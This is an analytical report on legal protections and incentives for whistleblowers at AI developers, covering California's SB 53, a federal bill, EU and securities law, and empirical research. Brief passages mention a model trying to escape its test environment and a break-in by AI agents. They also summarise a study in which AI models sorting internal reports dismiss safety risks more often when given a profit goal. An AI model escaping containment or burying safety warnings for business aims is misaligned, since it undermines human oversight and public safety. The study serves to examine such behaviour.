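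The law also protects covered employees only when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside safety organisations. A company can't use a contract to stop a protected report, so it couldn't enforce an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one against an employee who went to the attorney general.

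LawAI doubts that the attorney general could do much with some of these reports, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour either.

### The internal channel and the burden of proof

A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

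This could make directors less dependent on what executives choose to tell them. A tester's warning should now reach the board within three months even if the chief executive dislikes it. But three months is too slow for a launch planned for next week, and the directors don't have to act on the warning. Anonymity is also weak in a small team. If only four people have seen a test result, a manager can probably guess who reported it.

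LawAI found that the law's wording lets an employee use the anonymous channel after forming a concern in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and not be protected by this part of the law.

An employee who sues must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

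In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, a covered employee in a similar dispute wouldn't have to disprove the company's explanation if she could show that a protected report had contributed to her dismissal.

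A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees as well as the remedies in California's other employment laws. Fines are much less of a threat because LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 for each act of retaliation. At its October rate of sales, Anthropic took in that much in about four seconds.

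### How many employees does SB 53 cover?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer. San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this group, and that the final law leaves out thousands of staff. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, later said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

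LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says the wording is unclear. A narrow reading could include only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks, while a broad one could include anyone who helps protect the company's models from theft. A court may eventually have to choose between them. If a company had 5,000 employees, of whom 100 studied catastrophic risks, 200 did other safety work and 400 worked on security, the law would cover 2% of the staff on the narrow reading and 14% on the broad one.

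The other employees still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a manager. SB 53 made several kinds of corporate dishonesty about safety illegal, so an accountant who learns that the company has ignored its own safety framework is protected when reporting it. The accountant has much less protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation.

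SB 53's main new protection is for employees who report a catastrophe they predict. San Francisco Public Press treats this as an exception and says the law otherwise protects employees only after harm has occurred. That overstates the law's weakness in one respect, because the list of past injuries and losses helps define which employees are covered, not what they may report. Critics have a better argument about the threshold for a catastrophe, since a tester who expects a model to cause 40 deaths falls short of it and needs another legal basis for reporting the danger.

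The biggest gap in legal protection is for contractors. San Francisco Public Press reports that they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that developers frequently use them to test models. A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but relying on that would put their career at risk.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, numbered S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. A covered person could report a danger to Congress, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a manager. If the company retaliated, they could sue for their job back and twice their lost pay.

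The bill had not become law by early November 2026. Grassley had tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

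They would do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won majorities in both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party plans to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A separate AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also affect employees in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

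The whistleblower bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 people, but only if the company failed to respond appropriately. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, proposes deleting this condition. Suppose the testers ask for six weeks and managers give them one. The company could argue that one week was an appropriate response, so the testers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that one week wasn't enough.

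Gitau and colleagues support the bill but propose many changes. For example, the bill protects employees who report violations of federal law, but most law written specifically for AI safety comes from the states. The bill might not protect an employee who told a federal agency that a developer had broken SB 53, a state law. They would extend the bill to cover state AI laws and to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

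The most expensive gap in protection for senior staff is that they may not be compensated for lost shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer is out of work for two years and also loses $5 million of unvested shares. The lost salary is about $560,000, so double back pay comes to $1.1 million, which is only a fifth of the total loss if the court doesn't also compensate the engineer for the shares. Courts have disagreed about whether to compensate employees for lost shares, and the proposed amendment would settle the question by counting equity as part of back pay.

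Other amendments deal with pressure that back pay can't fix:

- **Visas.** Many researchers can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them. The government would let those who face retaliation stay and work while their complaint is pending.
- **Timing.** Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the company proved otherwise. California already has such a presumption for employees who report violations of law.
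- **Fines.** A company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. On revenue of $81 billion, that would be $810 million.
- **Silence.** The law would ban contracts that discourage reporting, even if nobody ever tried to enforce them.

The last change reflects how OpenAI's exit agreements worked. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's vested equity, but an employee who believed it might still had a reason to keep quiet.

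### European law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and people who work for a supplier. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. This could matter in AI, since LawAI observes that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the field.

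An employee in Europe has to prove less to win a retaliation case. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its decision. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, but employees can go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel for such reports in November 2025.

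The Directive also protects some people who go to the press. They qualify if they reported to the authorities and didn't get appropriate action in time. They also qualify if they have reasonable grounds to believe, for example, that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem, perhaps because they are working with the company.

The Directive, too, protects reports of breaches of law but not reports of danger as such. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, even if it never made a public promise about that danger.

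This mainly helps people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if their employer then fires them, an American court is unlikely to apply French or Irish employment law. Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on a 1998 British law, which protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken the law.

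### What changed when Anthropic listed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or violations of securities rules. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Employees can report to a federal agency, Congress or a manager. Those who face retaliation can seek their jobs back, lost pay and other damages, but they normally have only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

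The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added double back pay for people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who tells only a manager can't use Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation. Under the act, a whistleblower whose report leads to penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect.

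Before Anthropic listed, Dodd-Frank and the SEC's ban on contracts that impede reports already applied to it in some circumstances, because private companies can also commit securities fraud. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken that ban. The listing gave Anthropic's staff the protections of Sarbanes-Oxley, which also cover reports made only to a manager. As a listed company, Anthropic now also makes regular statements to investors that could turn out to be false.

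If an employee knows that a Claude model has already caused a serious incident, but the company's next quarterly filing describes such an incident only as a possibility, the employee could reasonably suspect a violation of securities law and report it to a manager or the SEC. Alphabet's description of the Google+ bug had a similar fault.

Securities law gives the same employee much less help if the company is honest with investors about its risks. Anthropic's filing, for example, warned investors about catastrophic risks. An employee who thinks one of those dangers is close can't easily claim the company hid it, so the concern is harder to present as fraud.

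xAI's employees probably gained the same protection when SpaceX, its parent company, listed in June 2026. Dodd-Frank extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries after the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, as Gitau and colleagues recount. OpenAI's staff will have to wait until it goes public.

### Four people with the same bad news

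Suppose the invented developer is a listed company in California. Its filter blocks 93% of cyberattack requests instead of the 99% the company promised in its framework. Managers release the model anyway and claim in a published report that the company followed the framework. Four people find out that this claim is false.

**A risk evaluator at the company** has the strongest protection. She is very likely a covered employee because her job is to assess such dangers, and she can report both the broken promise and the false report. If the company also misled investors about something important to them, she can add a securities complaint. She loses most of this protection if the framework is vague, because the attack needs a human to direct it and the company has made no clear promise to break.

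**An engineer on the payments team** sees the 93% figure in an internal chat. He probably isn't a covered employee, but California's general law protects him if he reports a suspected violation to the attorney general or his manager. He has less protection if he instead learns that the model once tried to escape its test environment and the company has broken no rule. The evaluator could report that as a possible catastrophic risk. The engineer's safest course may be to tell her, though SB 53 doesn't clearly protect him for doing so.

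A lawsuit against xAI may show how much the general law helps such people. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer claims the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its Grok chatbot. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in June that he now heads an AI safety think tank. Section 1102.5 would protect him only if he reasonably believed that he was reporting a violation of law and not merely a bad product.

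**An employee of an outside testing firm** ran the test that produced the 93% figure. SB 53 doesn't protect her because the developer doesn't employ her. The federal bill in its present form wouldn't either, since it covers the developer's contractors but not their employees. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors, so she might have a claim if her firm punished her for reporting fraud. Whether she would have one is less clear if the firm tests models without payment, as METR did at Anthropic.

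When an employee of an outside testing firm reports a danger, even a good retaliation law might not cover the most likely punishment, which is that the developer stops inviting the firm to test its models. The employee keeps her job, but her firm loses its access. Gitau and colleagues propose letting organisations sue as well as individuals, which would at least give the firm a way to complain.

**A researcher who goes to a newspaper** takes the greatest legal risk. None of the US laws described above clearly protects him, even if everything he tells the reporter is true. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper, because the press wasn't one of the recipients Congress had listed. That court's rulings bind federal courts in California.

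The company could also sue the researcher for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but not to people who disclose it to a journalist. If he worked in Paris, he might have a defence under the EU Directive, provided he had gone to the authorities first or qualified for one of the exceptions.

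### What the companies promise

An employee may also have rights under the company's own whistleblowing policy. If the company publishes that policy, outsiders can compare it with what the company does, and worried employees can read it at home without leaving a record on the company's network. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven AI developers it graded that had published its full policy.

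OpenAI's policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees can go to government agencies. Anthropic made narrower promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of that policy to the executive responsible for it. Complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that no agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. It had found that some of its past severance agreements restricted criticism, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce those terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

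Anthropic's promise about public criticism goes further than California law, which protects only reports made to certain recipients. But the promise doesn't permit employees to reveal the company's secrets, so a researcher could call a launch reckless but might still break a confidentiality agreement by publishing the test result that proved it.

Google, Microsoft and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and provide ways to report misconduct. Google's code protects workers who report a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. As under most whistleblower statutes, a researcher worried about a model that meets every company rule may not be protected, because there is no violation to report. xAI's 2025 risk framework mentions employees' right to tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but gives little detail about how the company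 would handle an internal report.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A description of how to get past a safety filter could help criminals, and details of how a company trains its models could help rivals catch up. Even researchers who want AI development to slow down have reason to worry about leaked training details, since they could speed up the race.

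Companies also fear false alarms. A tester may see one alarming result without knowing that a colleague has already fixed the problem, and publishing it could panic customers. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also complain to gain legal protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if more people have these protections, more might use them unfairly. He said the bill's supporters took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

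These arguments are stronger against leaks to the press than against reports to a regulator. California keeps employees' reports out of public records, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other agencies. The reasonable-cause requirement gives companies some defence against careless or invented complaints. Limiting which employees are protected is a cruder safeguard, because a payments engineer with solid evidence gets less protection than a safety tester with weaker evidence.

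If the law protected any employee who went to the press after an internal report failed, some would do so even though a manager had properly considered their concern and disagreed. The EU reduces this risk by making protection for public disclosure depend on whether the authorities had a fair chance to act. But a regulator without technical experts may take months to understand a report about a model that the company plans to release next week.

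OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell discipline for a confidentiality breach from retaliation. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

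Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI had let METR and another research group examine internal records of the break-in, so some conversations with outsiders were part of the work. If the company's account is correct, it enforced an ordinary rule. Even if Balesni's is correct, SB 53 may not help him much, because it does not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. He would have a stronger case if he had first raised the same concerns with a manager and could show that this contributed to his dismissal.

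## Does protected reporting change what companies do?

Companies seem to behave better when employees can safely report problems, though most of the measured improvements are modest, and they depend on someone acting on the reports. Nearly all the research concerns fraud, injuries and other things that had already happened, while safety staff at AI developers mostly worry about harm that hasn't happened yet.

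### The employee's decision

An employee who knows about a danger has a reason to report it if

p × G > r × L

Here p is the chance that somebody acts on the report, and G is the value of fixing the danger, measured as the most the employee would personally pay to have it fixed. r is the chance of retaliation, and L is what the employee would lose if that happened.

Take a tester with $5 million of unvested shares who would give up $2 million to stop the release of a model with a weak filter. If reporting carries a 20% risk of losing the shares, it costs her $1 million in expectation. A good retaliation law might cut the risk to 5% and the expected cost to $250,000. Her decision then depends on how likely anyone is to act:

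| Chance that someone acts | Expected good | 20% risk of retaliation (costs $1 million) | 5% risk of retaliation (costs $250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.2 million | Reports | Reports |
| 30% | $600,000 | Stays silent | Reports |
| 10% | $200,000 | Stays silent | Stays silent |

The law changes her decision only in the middle row. Without it, she needs at least a 50% chance that someone will act, and with it she needs 12.5%. In the bottom row, the law reduces her risk of retaliation just as much, but she still has no reason to speak. A regulator with enough staff to investigate her report could change her mind even if that risk fell no further.

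Real employees have the same doubt. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that they often don't know about regulators' whistleblower programmes or aren't sure that regulators would investigate. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites critics who say that only 30 to 50 people sort those tips. Each of them would have to sort about 500 or more a year.

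The model leaves out some important factors. If five colleagues have seen the same test result, each may wait for another to take the risk of reporting it. Some people would also report a serious danger regardless of the consequences for themselves, and others would never report one.

### Does protection lead to more reports?

Researchers can't easily vary the risk of retaliation, but they can study changes in how much it harms employees. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) looked at large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, employees sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety. The violations regulators found and the penalties they imposed also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more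 likely.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates from these results that a law that fully protected whistleblowers' jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law works that well, so this is best read as an upper limit for job protection. Unemployment benefits would barely affect an AI researcher's decision to report, because they are tiny compared with $5 million of shares. A comparable change for that researcher would be a rule that the company can't cancel the shares.

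More complaints are useful only if workplaces become safer. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) tested whether protecting workers has this effect, using a change in American employment law. US employers can normally dismiss people for any reason, but from the 1970s many state courts forbade them to fire workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation after an injury. The number of states with this kind of exception rose from one (California) in 1970 to 42 by 1990.

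Injury rates fell by 11% to 13% in states that adopted the exception, compared with states that hadn't. The fall began the year after adoption and lasted several years, and employers also complied better with safety rules. This is the most direct evidence that protection changes what companies do. But the exception also protected injury claims, which raise an employer's insurance costs, so whistleblowing may explain only part of the fall.

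Protections passed by legislatures had less consistent effects. Johnson and colleagues found that they improved safety mainly where employers faced large penalties for violating them. The court-made exception was expensive to ignore because workers could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed lost pay. By that standard, California's fine of up to $10,000 for retaliating against AI safety staff is much too small to matter, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of a lawsuit.

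*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Konstantinos Bozos and others, studied state laws that protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them. Injuries fell at workplaces in states that adopted these laws, relative to the same company's workplaces elsewhere. They fell more in industries where workers change jobs often and where workers had unions, which can explain the law and help with a claim. Few AI researchers have a union, but they can find other jobs easily, which may also help.

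### Who exposes fraud

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to try to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the company's auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%.

Dyck and colleagues credited whoever first publicly exposed each fraud. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. The method probably undercounts employees, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist. It also misses any fraud that nobody discovered or that a company stopped early after an internal report.

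Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the retaliation protection in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected who exposed fraud. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding it. The data end only two years after these changes, so they may miss a slower effect on employees. Still, the comparison suggests that requiring people with access to company information to look for fraud can work faster than protecting people who choose to report it.

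### Paying whistleblowers

A reward gives the tester more reason to report. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often use this law. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

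*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test because it compares regions where the rewards changed. Three appeals-court decisions made these lawsuits more profitable for whistleblowers in some parts of the United States, and whistleblowers there filed 6.9% more of them. The Justice Department also investigated their claims for longer, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement. If rewards mainly attracted baseless claims, both would have fallen. Employees were no less likely to have told their company first.

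The rewards seemed to make up for the financial harm. Whistleblowers earned up to 8.6% less than similar colleagues, or about $6,500 a year, while the expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover the loss for 21 years. The income figures are rough because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood.

These sums look very different at an AI developer. At the pay that Gitau and colleagues cite for an Anthropic engineer, $140,000 is three months' income. Rewards are also paid out of penalties, so a large reward requires a large penalty. California's maximum fine for breaking its AI safety law is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would give the tester $300,000. A 10% chance of getting it would add $30,000 to the left side of her sum. In the bottom row of the table, this brings the total to $230,000, still less than her expected loss of $250,000.

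Very large rewards could also discourage managers from telling workers about defects. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model in which a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward for reporting is too tempting, the manager says nothing and the defect remains. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, but companies do respond to legal risk by controlling information, as Google did when it tried to limit what its staff wrote down.

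### What companies do after a report

In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, employees said that companies mostly ignored their warnings. Only 6% of companies opened an internal investigation, and 10% tried to cover up the problem. More than a third fired the whistleblower. These figures come only from the employees' accounts. They also exclude companies that fixed the problem, because employees there had little reason to sue.

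Companies may still change once an allegation reaches the government. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that, compared with similar companies, those facing whistleblower allegations misreported their finances less afterwards and avoided tax less aggressively. The improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. The sample was 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the Department of Labor about retaliation, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

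That design can't show how companies respond to reports that don't lead to a retaliation complaint, which probably includes most reports that go well. Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, because a company whose accounts are unusually misleading one year is likely to look more normal later. The result is more believable because *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links whistleblower involvement to larger fines and longer prison sentences for executives, which give companies a good reason to fix their accounting.

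Most problems never reach a regulator. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Over half were about personnel matters such as harassment, and 8.1% were about workplace safety. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.

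In an earlier draft, hotline use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). A board therefore shouldn't assume that many reports mean the company is in trouble, or be reassured by having none.

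The hotline may account for only part of the improvement. Managers who encourage staff to report problems probably run the company carefully in other ways, and according to the draft, companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. An AI developer that installs a hotline but keeps the same managers might see little improvement.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 past whistleblower cases to learn what an AI whistleblower office would need to offer. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording 58 facts from interviews and news reports. They gave a range when the sources left a fact uncertain.

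Organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of these whistleblowers, and at least 13% received death threats. Reporting hurt the careers of roughly half. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, though a third or more also had a grudge. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it, which suggests that the internal route often failed.

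Whistleblowers were about as likely to doubt that anyone would act as to fear retaliation. The sources were clear enough to judge this doubt in only 17 cases, and it was present in 12. Those 12 people reported anyway, but others with the same doubt presumably stayed silent, so they aren't on a list of whistleblowers.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the study's main weakness, along with its small size, is how its sample was selected. All 30 people succeeded in getting attention and most became famous, so we can learn little from them about what makes a report succeed. Only 13% sought anonymity, for example, but anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The study's recommendations are sensible but rest partly on other research. They include rewards, anonymous reporting, enough staff to process tips and an advice service for people who are unsure whether to report.

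Reporting a company may harm the person who does it, which strengthens the case for an advice service. Beri and Baker describe a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues in which 13 of 26 people who reported drug companies for fraud had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger group and found no meaningful increase in divorces or legal trouble. Of the 89 people whose careers they could follow, 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. Both studies could be right, because Dey and colleagues relied on public records, which don't show panic attacks.

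### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on political misinformation at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September.

The documents showed managers trading safety against engagement, meaning how much people react to and share posts. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts likely to get comments and shares, and its own researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage. Staff tested a partial fix for posts about politics and health, but according to a 2020 memo, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it to other subjects if that would materially reduce engagement.

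Other documents described research in which about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the surveys were small and that on most questions more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But the research clearly existed, and the company had clearly kept it private.

Within about two weeks of the first article, Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Haugen testified in the Senate in October, and a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation in November. Instagram then added tools for parents and, in 2024, made teenagers' accounts private by default.

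The legal consequences took much longer. More than 40 states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in October 2023. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety in August 2026, almost five years after the first article. Parents, school districts and later whistleblowers also pushed for this, so it wasn't due to Haugen alone. The SEC doesn't appear to have brought a case over her complaints.

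Haugen was unusually well placed to report. Her documents made action likely, and she had little to lose because she had already left. She told The New York Times that well-timed cryptocurrency investments had made her financially secure. A researcher with a mortgage and unvested shares would face a much harder choice.

Frances Haugen's disclosures may also have made Meta more secretive. In 2025, other whistleblowers told Congress that after 2021 the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked sensitive research on children's safety. Meta denied suppressing research. If the accusation is true, future whistleblowers will have fewer documents to disclose.

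### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, as head of security in 2020 and dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent US authorities a complaint alleging that the company had serious security weaknesses, had misled regulators about them and gave far too many employees access to sensitive systems. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

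Zatko testified in the Senate on 13 September 2022, the same day Twitter's shareholders approved its sale to Elon Musk for $44 billion. Musk was trying to get out of the purchase and had added Zatko's claims to his legal case, but he completed the deal in October at the original price. He then dismissed about half the staff, and the company's heads of security, privacy and compliance resigned within two weeks of the takeover.

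No penalty based on Zatko's complaint appears to have become public by late 2026. Musk renamed the company X, and it now belongs to SpaceX through xAI. Because of Musk's takeover, we can't know whether Twitter's old managers would have fixed the problems. The case also shows that a company can change owners before regulators finish looking into a warning.

Zatko did better than most whistleblowers. Before his complaint became public, Twitter had agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation, and he later took senior technology jobs in the US government. He was reasonably well protected, but there is little sign that his report made Twitter's users safer.

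### When an AI system sorts the reports

A company that receives thousands of internal reports might ask an AI model to decide which ones deserve the board's attention. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how a profit goal would affect that decision.

In the experiment, eight AI models reviewed documents for an invented maker of cleaning products. Each document contained a borderline warning sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one, near-accidents were several times more common on the night shift, and the plant's safety manager put this down to that shift's good reporting habits. Each model reviewed the documents with and without an instruction to maximise the company's profitability. The instruction also warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious risks.

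Over 3,600 trials, the instruction made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases with the instruction and 74.4% without it. They almost always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but with the instruction they were more likely to use financial arguments to dismiss it and rated the same facts as less severe.

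In a follow-up with four of the models, goals such as efficiency and growth had a similar effect. A goal that mentioned only safety made almost no difference. When the goal combined profit and safety, the models still dismissed the risk 6.4 points more often than with no goal, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Three of the eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost no effect, while OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed the risk about 20 points more often. In a small additional test, letting o4-mini reason for longer removed most of the difference. These are 2025 models reading one document at a time, so newer ones might do better. When the danger was obvious, every model raised the alarm regardless of its instructions.

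That last result is only partly reassuring, because safety staff usually struggle to get borderline warnings heard. Suppose the protected tester thinks there is a 15% chance that someone will act on her report. Her expected good is $300,000, which exceeds her expected loss of $250,000, so she reports. If the company then adds a filter that cuts the share of reports reaching the board from 74.4% to 60.5%, her chance falls to about 12%. Her expected good drops to $244,000, which is less than her expected loss, so she stays silent.

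A company can reduce this problem fairly cheaply by leaving business goals out of the sorting model's instructions, having people read every report from safety staff, and checking a random sample of the reports the model dismissed. It can also submit invented warnings to see whether they reach a person. An AI developer has a further reason to use human readers, because a report may be about the model that would sort it.

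### Hidden facts and disputed forecasts

Reporting works best when someone is hiding a fact that others would act on. Haugen's documents, for example, showed what Facebook knew. The recipient can check such evidence without trusting the person who sent it, so falsified financial accounts can start an investigation even if the employee who supplied them has a grudge.

A tester who finds that the filter described earlier blocks 93% of requests instead of the promised 99% can give a regulator a figure to verify. If the company had promised nothing and published the 93%, she could report only her belief that it was too low, and managers could reply that it was good enough.

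The outcome of a release may not settle the argument either. Suppose the tester puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% and the managers put it at 0.5%. Even if the tester is right, 98 out of 100 such releases would avoid one, and the managers would usually seem to have been right. A regulator would need its own experts and tests to decide between the two estimates, and few regulators have them.

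A report about a disputed risk can still be useful if it reveals how the company made its decision. Managers may have wrongly told the board that the testers agreed to the release, or left the lowest test result out of a summary. Directors who learn these facts may decide differently. But if the directors already know everything the tester knows and still want to launch, another report won't stop them.

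## Can safety staff be given the power to stop a release?

A company can give safety staff the power to stop a release, but that power tends to fail when the managers it restrains also control the staff's pay, budget and information. American coal miners have had a version of this power for decades. At the leading AI developers, chief executives and directors can halt a release, while safety staff mostly advise.

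### From advice to a veto

Suppose the testers ask for six more weeks and the product managers refuse. What happens next depends on what rights the testers have.

| Right | What happens after the refusal |
|---|---|
| Advice | The launch goes ahead, and the testers' opinion stays on file |
| A hearing | The launch goes ahead unless the board hears the testers and steps in |
| A delay | The launch waits for a fixed time, or until a named senior person overrules the testers |
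| A veto | The launch waits until the testers agree or someone outside management overrules them |

A veto isn't always more effective than advice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to decide from actual control over decisions, which often belongs to whoever has the information. If ten of a company's releases are dangerous, a safety chief with a veto who hears about three can stop three at most, while an adviser who hears about nine and persuades managers half the time stops four or five.

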